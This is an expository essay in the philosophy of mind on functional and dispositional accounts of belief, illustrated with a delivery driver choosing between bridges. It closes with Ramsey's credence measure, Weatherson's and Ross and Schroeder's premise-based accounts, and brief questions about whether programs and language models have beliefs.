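# Belief as readiness to reason from or act on a proposition, and whether machines can have it

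## Believing, accepting and entertaining a proposition

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has towards anything she takes to be true. This includes creeds and considered opinions, but also much more ordinary things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised 2023), Eric Schwitzgebel counts among our beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. The philosophical use of the word doesn't imply doubt, as "I believe so" often does in conversation. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an entry in a newer encyclopedia of cognitive science, similarly define it as regarding something as true.

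That definition leaves much unexplained, because "regarding as true" is hardly clearer than "believing". Many philosophers have tried to improve on it by asking what difference a belief makes to the person who has it. Someone who believes a proposition is ready to act on it and to use it as a premise in reasoning. On a functional account, believing consists in this readiness or some richer version of it. If so, it is reasonable to ask whether a computer program that plans from sentences in its memory also has beliefs.

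### Four attitudes to one proposition

A driver carries parcels from a depot to the villages across a river. The trip takes 20 minutes by the north bridge and 45 by the south bridge, but the north bridge sometimes closes for repairs. The sentence "the north bridge is open" expresses a proposition, something true or false. A German colleague who says "die Nordbrücke ist offen" expresses the same proposition, which is why philosophers distinguish the proposition from the sentence. The driver can take various attitudes towards the proposition, which philosophers call propositional attitudes. She may hope that the north bridge is open, doubt that it is, or fear that it is, if she would rather take the longer route.

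Entertaining a proposition, the least committal of the three attitudes, means having it in mind and understanding it without taking a stand on its truth. H. H. Price gives the standard treatment in *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (I)*, one of the Gifford Lectures he dates to Aberdeen in 1960 (*Preface*). Anyone who understands his example, "There is a mouse in the bathroom", knows what it would be like for it to be true, but may have no reason to accept or reject it. We can also understand a proposition without knowing how to check it, such as the claim that it rained on Neptune three hours ago. The driver entertains her proposition when she reads "north bridge open" on an undated leaflet, understands it, and forms no view. Price holds that doubting, supposing, hoping and assenting all involve entertaining a proposition, and that each adds something to it.

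Someone who supposes a proposition also uses it in reasoning, but only temporarily. The driver, wondering whether to offer a customer an early slot, supposes that the north bridge is open, works out that she would arrive by 9.20, and then drops the supposition.

Accepting a proposition means adopting it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. The driver privately doubts that the north bridge is open, but she accepts that it is when her dispatcher tells everyone to plan the morning on that assumption and she loads the van accordingly. Schwitzgebel describes acceptance as more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular practical situation. A person who accepts a proposition decides to stop inquiring and proceed with the task.

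Suppose a woman crossed a bridge last night. She believes that it is open this morning if she takes it to be open and turns north toward it at the junction without questioning this.

An onlooker at that junction could not tell the driver who believes from the driver who merely accepts, because both turn north. One of the main disputes between defenders and critics of a functional account of belief is whether the two drivers differ in some way that the account can capture.

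All of this concerns outright belief, which a person either has or lacks. Confidence comes in degrees, which philosophers call credences and measure on a scale from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose the driver thinks the north bridge is three times as likely to be open as shut. Her credence that it is open is then 0.75, and on the usual treatment she should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is shut.

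In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel reports a difficulty with treating outright belief as simply high credence. A woman with one ticket in a large, fair lottery is almost certain that she will lose, yet some people find it natural to say that she does not believe she will lose and regards it as an open question. She may also believe outright that her son is at school, though with rather less confidence. If this description is right, she is more confident of something she does not believe than of something she does believe.

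### Beliefs held while asleep

The driver goes to bed believing that the north bridge is open. It would be odd to say that she stops believing this while she sleeps because she is not thinking about it. If believing a proposition required thinking about it, we would lose most of our beliefs whenever we fell asleep. Price gives another example in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from the Gifford Lectures. He had believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, but for nearly all of that time he was not thinking about it.

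The sleeping driver has a disposition, a standing tendency to do something in certain conditions. The stock example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is the tendency of a glass to shatter when struck. The glass has that tendency even if nothing ever strikes it. Price spells out such claims as a series of "if" statements. To call a rubber band elastic is to say that if someone stretched it and let go, it would spring back to about its old length, that if someone bent it, it would recover its shape, and so on. For the driver, the statements might be that if someone woke her and asked, she would say the bridge was open, that if she had a parcel for the far bank, she would head north, and that if she found a barrier across the road, she would be surprised.

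Dispositions can be brief. In Price's example, a motorist sees what looks like a pool of water on a hot road, believes for a second or two that it is water, and then recognises it as a mirage.

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "believe". The driver believes the proposition dispositionally all night, and she believes it occurrently at the junction, when it comes to mind and she relies on it. Philosophers have disagreed about which sense is basic. On the older view, which Price traces through Locke, Hume and Newman, belief proper is a mental event, either an act of assent or a certain vividness in how the idea appears. The sleeper believes only in the sense that she would undergo such an event if she considered the question. Defenders of the dispositional view hold that the thought at the junction manifests the belief, as shattering manifests a glass's fragility, and that it is a mistake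 to call the thought itself a believing. Price preferred the dispositional view, but he kept acts of assent as one important way in which a belief shows itself.

Whether belief is an inner event or a disposition affects how anyone finds out what a person believes. If it is an inner event, the driver can look inward and report it. If it is a disposition, Price argues, she has to learn about it from its manifestations, much as other people do, and "I believe the bridge is open" is a sort of hypothesis about herself. He still thought it worth asking her, because her assent when she considers the proposition is strong evidence that she believes it. That evidence is not quite conclusive, since the rest of what she does and feels may suggest that she does not.

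### The functional idea in two forms

A functional role includes both what typically causes a state and what the state typically causes, whereas a disposition concerns only what the state leads to. Levin's *Functionalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state belongs to its type because of its role in a larger system, whatever its internal constitution. Schwitzgebel draws a comparison with a hard drive. Engineers could build one from plastic or steel, with magnetic tape or lasers, and it would still be a hard drive so long as it entered certain states under certain promptings and later produced the right outputs.

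For belief, Schwitzgebel lists four causal links that philosophers have often treated as characteristic, and the driver illustrates each of them.

- She believes that the north bridge is open whenever the barrier is up, and that the barrier is up. Thinking about these together typically causes her to believe that the bridge is open.
- Watching traffic cross the bridge in good light typically causes the same belief.
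- She believes that driving north will get the parcels delivered, and she wants them delivered. With no stronger desire pulling the other way, she typically forms the intention to drive north.
- When someone asks and she has no reason to hide her opinion, she typically says that the bridge is open.

The first two links concern where a belief comes from, and the last two concern its effects. In Schwitzgebel's classification, a dispositional account is roughly a functional account that defines belief only by its effects.

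The functional idea has two main forms, based on the two of those effects that have attracted the most attention. In the first, believing that the north bridge is open means being ready to act as if it were open. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite developed a version of this view in the early 1930s. In the second, believing it means being ready to use it as a premise. Price takes this idea from Frank Ramsey, who held that coming to believe something meant adding it to one's stock of premises.

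The second form includes the first and adds theoretical reasoning to it. Two lectures later in the Gifford Lectures, in *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price observes that acting as if a proposition were true amounts to using it as a premise in practical reasoning, which ends in a decision about what to do. He then asks why its use should be limited to practical reasoning. On her day off, with nowhere to go, the driver may still infer from the bridge being open that the repair crew has finished and that the south road will be quiet. She relies on the proposition in Price's sense even if she does nothing about it, because it is available to her for inferences of every kind.

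Price thought this extension, which he called the spreading of belief, was one of the most important signs that a person believes something. His example is a man who says at two o'clock that the college quadrangle is square, walks round it two minutes later, finds one side three yards longer than another, and is not surprised. We would wonder whether he had ever believed it, or whether he was half asleep.

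### Two questions about readiness

Supporters and critics of the functional idea disagree about whether such readiness is enough for belief. The driver with private doubts is one reason to think it is not, since for the whole morning she both acts on the proposition and plans from it. Those who think belief requires something more disagree about what that is. Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced. Others point out that a belief, unlike a supposition, is a mistake if the proposition is false. Price concluded that belief is a much broader disposition than readiness to act, a "multiform disposition" that shows itself in surprise, doubt, hope and fear as well as in action and inference.

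In other cases, a person seems convinced of a proposition but not ready to reason from it or act on it. Someone with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced a close relative, yet may go on living with the "impostor" and make little effort to find the missing relative. As Schwitzgebel recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny for this reason that the delusion is a belief, while others maintain that it is one or treat it as something in between.

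The other dispute is over whether it matters what kind of thing has the readiness. Schwitzgebel imagines a visitor called Rudolfo, who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Philosophers who share that reaction tend to think that the pattern of conduct and response settles the question, and that the machinery behind it matters only because it sustains the pattern. On the opposing view, which Jerry Fodor defended, a believer must have an inner representation of the proposition, something like a sentence in a language of thought, and that representation must play the right role in reasoning and planning. A functionalist can hold either view. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness matters. In *Superficialism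 about Belief, and How We Will Decide that Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel ties belief to what a creature would do, infer and consciously feel, so a being with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer.

Both disputes bear on machines, and people already make claims about machines that depend on the outcome, such as the claim that a machine lied. A driver who tells her dispatcher that the north bridge is open, when it is shut, has lied only if she believed it was shut. Otherwise she was wrong or careless. The same goes for a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions and follow instructions. Its false answers are easy to find, but calling one a lie, in the ordinary sense, means claiming that the model believed something else.

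Explanations of conduct work in a similar way. Suppose the driver is replaced by a route-planning program with the sentence "the north bridge is open" in its memory. If it sends a van to the bridge an hour after it closed, the natural explanation is that the program thought the bridge was open. Schwitzgebel expects this way of talking to become practically unavoidable with robots. He describes a nursing robot that heads for the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, unaware that someone has moved them, and delivery robots that do or do not "know" about a closed sidewalk. He proposes the term "belief*", with an asterisk, which implies the behavioural dispositions of belief but nothing about consciousness. He suspects that people will soon forget the asterisk and just say "belief".

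Larger claims about AI minds, such as that a system has wants or intentions, usually depend on its having beliefs. Wanting the parcels across the river is partly a tendency to do whatever one believes will get them there, and a system can hardly intend to take the north bridge if it has no view about where the bridge leads. Someone who denies that programs have beliefs will therefore find it hard to grant them wants and plans in the full sense. If readiness to reason from or act on a proposition is enough for belief, we have to decide whether the route planner already has beliefs.

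## Belief as readiness to act on a proposition

Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher and psychologist, wrote in 1859 that belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions. He explained belief by the will and the body's readiness to move, rather than by the vividness of an idea, as Hume had. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, recounts how Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, encountered this view at the Metaphysical Club, a discussion group where Nicholas St. John Green kept urging the others to define a belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". Peirce later said that pragmatism was scarcely more than a corollary of that definition.

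In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce says that a belief puts us in a condition to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises, rather than making us act at once. The sleeping driver is prepared to act in this sense. Peirce describes doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to escape and that has no such steady effect on conduct.

Many standing tendencies, such as a tendency to sneeze during a cold, are not beliefs. Peirce's example is his habit of putting his left leg into his trousers first. When he imagines getting dressed, he probably doesn't think about which leg goes in first. But when someone who believes that fire is dangerous imagines one breaking out beside her, she also imagines jumping back, and this rehearsal will affect what she does in a real fire. For Peirce, believing a proposition also means having a habit of acting in ways that will get the desired results only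 if the proposition is true. Turning north gets the driver's parcels across the river only if the north bridge is open.

On Engel's reading, the effects Peirce had in mind here were largely other beliefs, and he thought a belief's inferential links with them made it the belief it is. He did not mean to define belief by outward behaviour. Later writers took the emphasis on action more literally.

### What "as if" means

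Braithwaite's version of the view, in an article of 1932–3, requires a believer to entertain the proposition and to be disposed to act as if it were true. Price explains in the Gifford Lectures that the first requirement is needed because people ate for centuries as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but could not believe this before anyone had the concept of a vitamin. Braithwaite also made some concessions to the older view, such as allowing that we sometimes have feelings of belief. Price sets these aside to test a purer version, which requires the disposition to act and only that the believer has entertained the proposition at some time.

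The difficulty is in the words "as if it were true". If they mean "as someone who believed it would", the definition is circular. They can hardly mean that the believer behaves differently from how he would if the proposition were false, since Price believed that Vladivostok was a large town and was doing exactly what he would have done if it had been a tiny village. It doesn't help to say that he would act on the belief if it became relevant to something he was doing, because a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may still eat one for breakfast, thinking it is a mushroom. He has to *believe* that the proposition is relevant, so the definition again uses the notion of belief.

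Price thought he could remove the circularity by restating the account in terms of Ramsey's stock of premises, since practical reasoning usually draws on several premises at once. The man at breakfast has "toadstools are poisonous" in his stock but not "this is a toadstool", and only the two together would keep him from eating the toadstool. This also means that we can seldom infer a single belief from a single action.

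### Ramsey at the crossroads

Peirce, in remarks from 1898 quoted by Engel, distinguished full belief, a willingness to act on a proposition in vital crises, from opinion, a willingness to act on it in relatively insignificant affairs. This distinction suggests measuring how strongly someone believes a proposition by how much she would stake on it. Frank Ramsey worked out such a measure in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because we have hardly any feeling about the things we take most for granted.

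Ramsey imagines a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, but isn't certain, that one of the roads is right. He sets off along it and sees someone far off across the fields who could tell him whether it is. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he will go to ask. Let *d* be the greatest distance he would go, and *f(d)* the disadvantage to him of going that far. Arriving at the right place is worth *r* to him, and arriving at the wrong place is worth *w*. Let *p* be his credence that he is on the right road.

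If he asks, he is sure to arrive at the right place, but he pays for the detour, so asking is worth *r* − *f(d)*. If he carries on without asking, he has a chance *p* of getting *r* and a chance 1 − *p* of getting *w*, which is worth *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Because *d* is the furthest he would go, the two options are equally good at that distance:

*r* − *f(d)* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Rearranging gives *f(d)* = (1 − *p*)(*r* − *w*), and therefore

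*p* = 1 − *f(d)*/(*r* − *w*).

Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 60 more to him than arriving at the wrong one, and that he would accept a detour that leaves him worse off by at most 6. His credence is then 1 − 6/60, or 0.9. He thinks there is one chance in ten of losing 60, so removing the risk is worth 6 to him. If he would accept a detour that leaves him worse off by as much as 30, his credence is only 0.5.

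The calculation assumes that the person in the field knows the way and that the traveller weighs outcomes by their chances. It also assumes that someone already knows how much the traveller values each destination and dislikes walking.

### One action, many explanations

That last assumption is the source of the most familiar objection to action-based accounts. The traveller's willingness to give up 6 for the detour shows a credence of 0.9 only if 60 is at stake. If the right destination is worth just 12 more to him than the wrong one, the same detour shows a credence of 0.5. Someone watching him cross the field could not tell whether he was nearly sure with a lot to lose or quite unsure with little to lose. The driver's turn to the north also fits more than one belief. She may believe that the bridge is open and want to deliver her parcels, or believe that it is shut and want a long wait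 at the barrier because she earns by the hour. Similarly, Parikh (2007) points out in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience* that unless a person prefers to stay dry, her taking an umbrella does not show that she believes it is raining.

Ramsey's answer was to get the desires from choices as well. Suppose the driver would rather have Friday off than Monday. Her dispatcher offers to toss a coin and give her Friday for heads and Monday for tails, or the reverse if she prefers. If she doesn't otherwise care how the coin lands and has no preference between the two offers, her credence in heads must be one half, however strongly she prefers Friday. We can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a certain Wednesday and an even chance of Friday or Monday, Wednesday's value to her lies halfway between Friday's and Monday's. Enough comparisons of this kind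 give us a scale of value, from which we can work out her other credences.

The method requires consistent choices, which people often don't make. Parikh describes Carol, who assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of two events and 0.8 to at least one of them happening, though the last figure can't consistently exceed 0.6. Someone who bets with her at her own odds can arrange the stakes so that she loses money whatever happens. Parikh argues that nothing stops Carol from accepting the bets. Her beliefs are unwise, but she can hold them, and an account of belief should be able to describe her.

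Interpretationism, developed by Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is less exact and requires less of the believer. It says that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour as rational. In Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the test of an attribution is whether it usefully classifies a pattern of behaviour that someone shows or is prone to show. The interpreter attributes a whole set of beliefs and desires at once. A single turn to the north fits any number of pairs of belief and desire, but a month of driving fits far fewer. If the driver also phones customers to say that she will be early, swears at the traffic, and takes the south bridge on days when the radio reports a closure, it becomes hard to maintain that she wants to be paid for waiting. More recently, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism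 to investigate what ChatGPT wants.

The same approach deals fairly well with people who act as if a proposition were true without believing it. An actress who plays a courier in a film shouts "The north bridge is open!" and drives towards a bridge she knows is shut. Her belief that she is in a film and her wish to play the scene well explain everything she does, and she will stop when the director calls "cut". Price's example is King Canute, who sat on the shore and ordered the tide to turn back. He acted as if he ruled the sea because he believed he did not and wanted to prove his courtiers wrong.

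Price also mentions an Oxford teacher of his who bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle. The man did not believe either that Aristotle would win or that it would lose. Price argues that we cannot exclude the bet on the grounds that the man was not acting seriously, because "acting seriously" can only mean acting in accordance with one's beliefs, which would make the account circular again. An interpretationist can reply that the bet should be considered along with everything else the man did. He would presumably not have staked his house on the horse, and a taste for small jokes explains the bet better than a belief that the horse would win.

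Interpretationism does not require a believer to be able to speak. Parikh cites Ruth Marcus's example of a thirsty man and his dog in a desert who react the same way to a mirage, which makes it hard to say that only the man thinks he sees water. He also cites Ramsey's chicken, which has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now leaves such caterpillars alone, and in that sense believes they are poisonous.

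### Beliefs that nobody acts on

In the Gifford Lectures, Price says that he believed, on the authority of geologists, that Britain was once joined to the Continent where the Straits of Dover now are. He had never acted on this belief and did not expect to. A defender of the action-based account can say that he would have acted on it in other circumstances, such as if he had been a palaeontologist choosing where to look for fossils. Price grants this but objects that neither he nor anyone else could then find out that he had the belief, since the occasion for acting on it never arose. His saying that he had it would not help much, because these theorists maintain that what people do is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say.

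This objection is weaker if speech counts as action, as it does for Parikh, who includes "yes", "no" and "not sure" among a person's choices. Price kept speech separate because taking an umbrella uses the proposition that it will rain as a premise, whereas saying "it will rain" may only express the belief. But even if we accept his distinction, the objection shows only that action is too narrow a basis for the account. The Dover belief still shows itself when the subject comes up. Price would have been surprised to read that the Straits were older than the rocks on either side, and he would have inferred from this belief that animals could once have walked across.

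In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) bases his account on this wider range of responses. In his example, a person who believes there is beer in her fridge has behavioural dispositions: she tends to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. She also has what he calls phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as saying to herself "there's beer in my fridge" and feeling surprise if she opens it and finds none. Her cognitive dispositions include a tendency to conclude that there is beer in the house.

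Together these make up what he calls the dispositional stereotype for the belief, the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with it. To have the belief is just to match the stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. How close the match must be depends on the context and on what we want to know.

The account has to excuse some departures from what we expect of a believer. Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his guests that he has none. We still think he has the belief, because we expect him to go to the fridge once they leave. His silence wouldn't count against the belief either if speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel finds only a rough principle for these cases, which is that a departure is excusable when it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and gives us no reason to expect others. He concedes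 that this adds little to the ordinary practice of allowing exceptions to a generalisation. Someone determined to defend a doubtful attribution of belief therefore has some room to keep finding excuses.

The wider list also helps with an objection from Galen Strawson's book *Mental Reality* (1994). Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who have sensations and thoughts and care greatly about the weather. They expect rain and hope for sun, but they are incapable of any behaviour and do not even have dispositions to behave. If such creatures are possible, they have beliefs without any readiness to act. It is hard to see a reason to deny that they have beliefs, apart from a definition of belief in terms of action. On Schwitzgebel's account, they lack all the behavioural dispositions but have many of the others, such as dispositions to be surprised by a dry afternoon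 and to infer from dark clouds that it will rain. The example is a serious problem for Bain's claim that belief has no meaning apart from action, but much less of a problem for a functional account that includes reasoning.

### When words and conduct disagree

We sometimes say that a person "doesn't really believe" what he claims to believe, because he fails to act on it. Price says this of himself when he lends someone a valuable book, tells himself he is quite sure the borrower will return it, and yet writes his name and address on the flyleaf. But he thinks it is often unsafe to infer a lack of belief from conduct. A man who says that coal gas and air are explosive might smell something odd in his cellar, go in and strike a match. He would still hold the belief if he wanted to blow up the house for the insurance money, if he had a cold and didn't recognise the smell, or if he recognised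 it, panicked and did what he knew he should not do. In psychology, *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier theories failed to explain when a particular belief influences behaviour.

Some conflicts remain after these explanations are ruled out. Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term her black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when one of them writes an excellent essay than when another student does. Her bias also affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

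Tamar Gendler describes a visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who sincerely says that the glass will hold her, but who trembles, sweats and is eager to get across. Schwitzgebel adds the example of Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises that he must go another way, but he drives towards the closed bridge on each of the next two mornings.

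Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman attribute beliefs by what people say rather than how they behave. On their view, Juliet believes in equality, the visitor believes that she is safe, and Ben believes that the bridge is closed. Gendler calls whatever produces the trembling an *alief*, an automatic or habitual pattern of response that can conflict with what a person believes. She argues that beliefs change at once when the evidence changes. If an engineer told the visitor that the glass had cracked, she would stop saying that she was safe, but being told that it was sound would not stop her trembling. Zimmerman adds that it would be out of place to call someone like Ben ignorant or to try to argue him out of his mistake.

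In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne replies that what people say is often slow to follow the evidence too. A student shown a sound proof that there are different sizes of infinity may need several readings before he accepts it. A teenager may revise his opinion about the job market when his friends tell him it has changed, but ignore the same news from his family. Automatic responses also respond to some evidence. A baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land still runs to the right spot by watching it. The visitor might stop trembling if she jumped up and down on the glass and saw that it held. Schwitzgebel similarly replies to Zimmerman that we can remind Ben of the email, and that Ben can criticise himself afterwards for stupidly thinking the bridge was still open.

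David Hunter gives more weight to conduct. He holds that to believe something is to treat the world as if it were so, and that people can have beliefs they reject as false. This view captures what Juliet's students have reason to care about. But it makes her considered judgment irrelevant to what she believes, even though that judgment determines which side she takes in an argument and affects what she does when she is careful. As Schwitzgebel points out, hardly anyone would say "I believe that death is bad, but that belief is false". He also thinks that rejecting a belief is a partial failure to treat the world as if the belief were true.

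Other philosophers try to accommodate both views. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* defends the view that a person's confidence may change with the context, so that Ben, at his desk, is confident of the closure but loses that confidence in the car. Schwitzgebel asks what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither race nor intelligence. Keith Frankish, in a commentary on Marley-Payne, attributes two beliefs to her. One guides her when she reflects and the other operates by default, and they can contradict each other because they belong to largely separate systems of reasoning. Marley-Payne doubts that two systems are enough and prefers to say that a person believes a proposition relative to a task.

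Schwitzgebel himself thinks all of these people are in between believing and not believing. He compares them to a computer that is stable except after a print job. We can call it stable or unstable for some purposes, but to describe it accurately we have to say when it crashes. Similarly, it is fair to say that Juliet believes in equality when we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and that she doesn't when a black student asks a friend whether to take her class. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues for a demanding standard for belief on practical grounds, partly because it encourages people like Juliet to examine how they live as well as what they say.

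The in-between verdict is convincing for Juliet, whose grades are deliberate acts and draw on an assumption she rejects. It is less convincing for Gendler's visitor. When she decided to walk out over the canyon, she relied on the proposition that the glass would hold her, and on Price's version of the action-based account that is just what believing the proposition requires. She did not decide to tremble, and her hurry to get across may show only that she wants to stop being afraid. Ben's case is closer to Juliet's. On both mornings he steers for the bridge as though it were open, and he also forgets that his new route goes past the dry cleaner's and persuades his spouse to collect the cleaning. Still, he turns round as soon as he remembers the email, and nobody has to convince him again that the bridge is closed.

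## Belief as readiness to use a proposition as a premise

Conduct is an imperfect guide to belief partly because people can reach the same decision by different reasoning. Brian Weatherson (2024), in the book chapter *Belief*, describes two fans of the Boston Red Sox, the baseball team that won the World Series in 2004. Each fan can take one of two free bets. Bet A pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year. Bet B pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. Sully takes B because he sees at once that it pays $10 more if the Red Sox win, and that neither bet pays if they lose. Mack wonders whether they won in 2004 or 2005. He decides that it was very probably 2004 and takes B too, because it is very probably the better bet.

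Only Sully used "the Red Sox won in 2004" as a premise. Mack's premise was that they very probably did. Julia Staffel, whom Weatherson quotes, treats this as one of the main differences between outright belief and high credence. Relying on an outright belief involves ruling out the possibility that it is false, while reasoning with a high credence leaves that possibility open. For example, one driver may turn north on the premise that the bridge is open, and another because she puts the chance that it is open at 0.95 and thinks the risk worth taking.

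On a simplified version of the account Weatherson gave in 2005, a person believes a proposition if her credence in it is above 0.5 and assuming it to be true would not change her answer to any question that interests her. This defines belief by the outputs of reasoning. For a perfectly rational person that often does no harm, because we can work back from her conclusions to her premises. But people reason badly, so we can't always infer their premises this way. A driver who takes the north bridge to be open may misread her map and head south. Weatherson now holds that the inputs to reasoning determine what someone believes.

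### Three definitions

Weatherson's slogan is that a person believes whatever she is willing to start from when she deliberates. He gives two conditions, which he thinks are roughly sufficient together. First, there must be some possible decision in which she would take the proposition as given. Sully, for example, takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004 when he compares his options only in cases where they won and finds that B comes out ahead in each. Second, she must be disposed to answer any question that currently interests her in the same way whether or not we add "if the proposition is true". Suppose a customer asks the driver, "When will you get here?" and then, "If the north bridge is open, when will you get here?" If the driver believes the bridge is open, she says 9.20 both times and works it out in the same way, except that the second question supplies one of her premises.

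In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) propose that at least part of the functional role of believing a proposition is a default disposition to treat it as true in reasoning. In practical reasoning, a person treats a proposition as true when she evaluates her options by the same procedure she would use on the condition that it is true. A believer does this automatically, but the disposition can give way when a mistake would obviously have bad consequences.

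Their example is Renzo, who has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, and if it does, he will also have to pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. In working this out, he treats several uncertain propositions as true, including that the fares have not gone up.

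Suppose he also allows for one chance in 10,000 that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. The average costs become $4.5002 and $3.0003. He still takes the express, as he would if he were certain the scanner would work. He acts as if it will work, but he does not treat this as true, because his calculation includes the possibility that it won't. On Ross and Schroeder's account, someone who always reasoned like this about the scanner would not believe outright that it will accept his ticket.

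Wedgwood's *Outright Belief* starts from a puzzle. Taking a proposition for granted seems the same as being certain of it, but we believe many things we are not certain of. Wedgwood believes that Dushanbe is the capital of Tajikistan, for example, but he is more confident that 1 + 1 = 2. To solve the puzzle, he proposes that each person has two sets of credences. Her theoretical credences reflect how much justification she has for each proposition, and her practical credences are the ones she bases her decisions on. An outright belief is a stable disposition to have a practical credence of 1 in a proposition, for at least all normal practical purposes. The driver may have a theoretical credence of 0.95 that the bridge is open, but a practical credence of 1 when she plans her deliveries.

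The words "default" and "stable" distinguish belief from other ways of using a proposition as a premise. A supposition is a premise for only one stretch of reasoning, and people sometimes adopt premises for their work that they do not believe.

Wedgwood reduces belief to practical credences, whereas Ross and Schroeder deny that it reduces to credences and preferences. They imagine Quirin, who treats a proposition as true when his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but treats it as merely very probable when his credence is higher than that. If belief were just a high enough credence, Quirin would believe the propositions in the higher range too, even though he never treats them as true. The case is strange, but it shows that no level of confidence guarantees that someone will use a proposition as a premise.

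### Why limited reasoners need premises

A person with unlimited time and memory might not need outright beliefs, because she could assign a credence to everything and weigh every possible outcome of each choice. For the rest of us, there are soon too many possibilities to consider. Ten uncertain propositions can be true or false in 1,024 combinations. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, accepted that in any decision we can actually make, we must treat some uncertain outcomes as certain. Wedgwood gives the example of choosing between a bus and a train from London to Oxford. He considers light and heavy traffic but leaves out the possibility that the bus will crash, although his evidence that it won't is imperfect.

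We also cannot always stop to ask whether it is safe to ignore a possibility. Ross and Schroeder point out that reasoning about this every time would require simplifying assumptions, and we would then have to reason about those as well. They conclude that we need automatic dispositions to take some things for granted. But we also need to be able to override these dispositions, because otherwise we would go on relying on a proposition even when it would be disastrous if it were false.

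Credences are also awkward to reason with. If the driver believes that a parcel is either in the van or at the depot, and then finds that it is not in the van, she concludes that it is at the depot. Suppose instead that she gives each premise a credence of 0.8. As Williamson (2020) observes of inferences of this form in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, her credence in the conclusion could then be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. To arrive at a single figure, she needs to know more about how the possibilities are related.

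Richard Holton compares outright belief with intention. A driver who settles on a route in the morning does not have to keep every alternative in mind, and settling what is true saves effort in a similar way. The driver would save very little effort if she reconsidered her route at every junction, so intentions need some resistance to reconsideration, and so do beliefs. Fogal's *Reasons and Belief* includes this resistance among the usual contrasts between full belief and mere confidence. Holton goes further and doubts that people have credences at all, as opposed to outright beliefs about how likely things are.

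Some evidence suggests that people simplify in this way even when they have no good reason to. Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy told some people that an animal in a story was a dog, and told others only that a character thought it was probably a dog. Both groups gave similar estimates of the chance that it chewed slippers, although the second group remembered that the identification was uncertain. This fits the claim that we tend to reason from simple premises, but it also shows that the habit can distort our probability judgments.

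### When a mistake would cost more

Suppose the driver's next customer lives between the two bridges, so that going round by the south bridge adds only 10 minutes to her trip. Her credence that the north bridge is open is 0.95. If she tries it and finds it shut, she will lose 60 minutes. Her expected loss from trying it is 0.05 × 60, or 3 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes the detour would add, so she drives north. She would reach the same decision with less work by reasoning from the premise that the bridge is open.

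Now suppose that she is driving an ambulance. Her patient can safely wait another ten minutes but not another hour, so finding the bridge shut would be as bad as losing 600 ordinary minutes. Her evidence is the same as before. The expected loss from trying the bridge is now 0.05 × 600, or 30, which is more than the loss of 10 from the detour, so she should take the detour. The premise that the bridge is open still favours going north. The two methods give different answers once the loss from a closed bridge exceeds 200 minutes, because 0.05 × 200 is 10. With a loss of 600, she would need a credence above about 0.983 that the bridge is open to justify going north.

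A sensible driver takes the detour, but it is less clear whether she has stopped believing that the bridge is open or still believes it and chooses not to rely on it.

She has stopped believing it, according to the view that Ross and Schroeder call pragmatic credal reductivism. They find this view in work by Dorit Ganson, by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, and in Weatherson's earlier account. On this view, someone believes a proposition when they are confident enough in it that acting as if it were true is rational in the choices that matter. A credence of 0.95 is high enough for decisions about parcels but too low for a decision about a patient.

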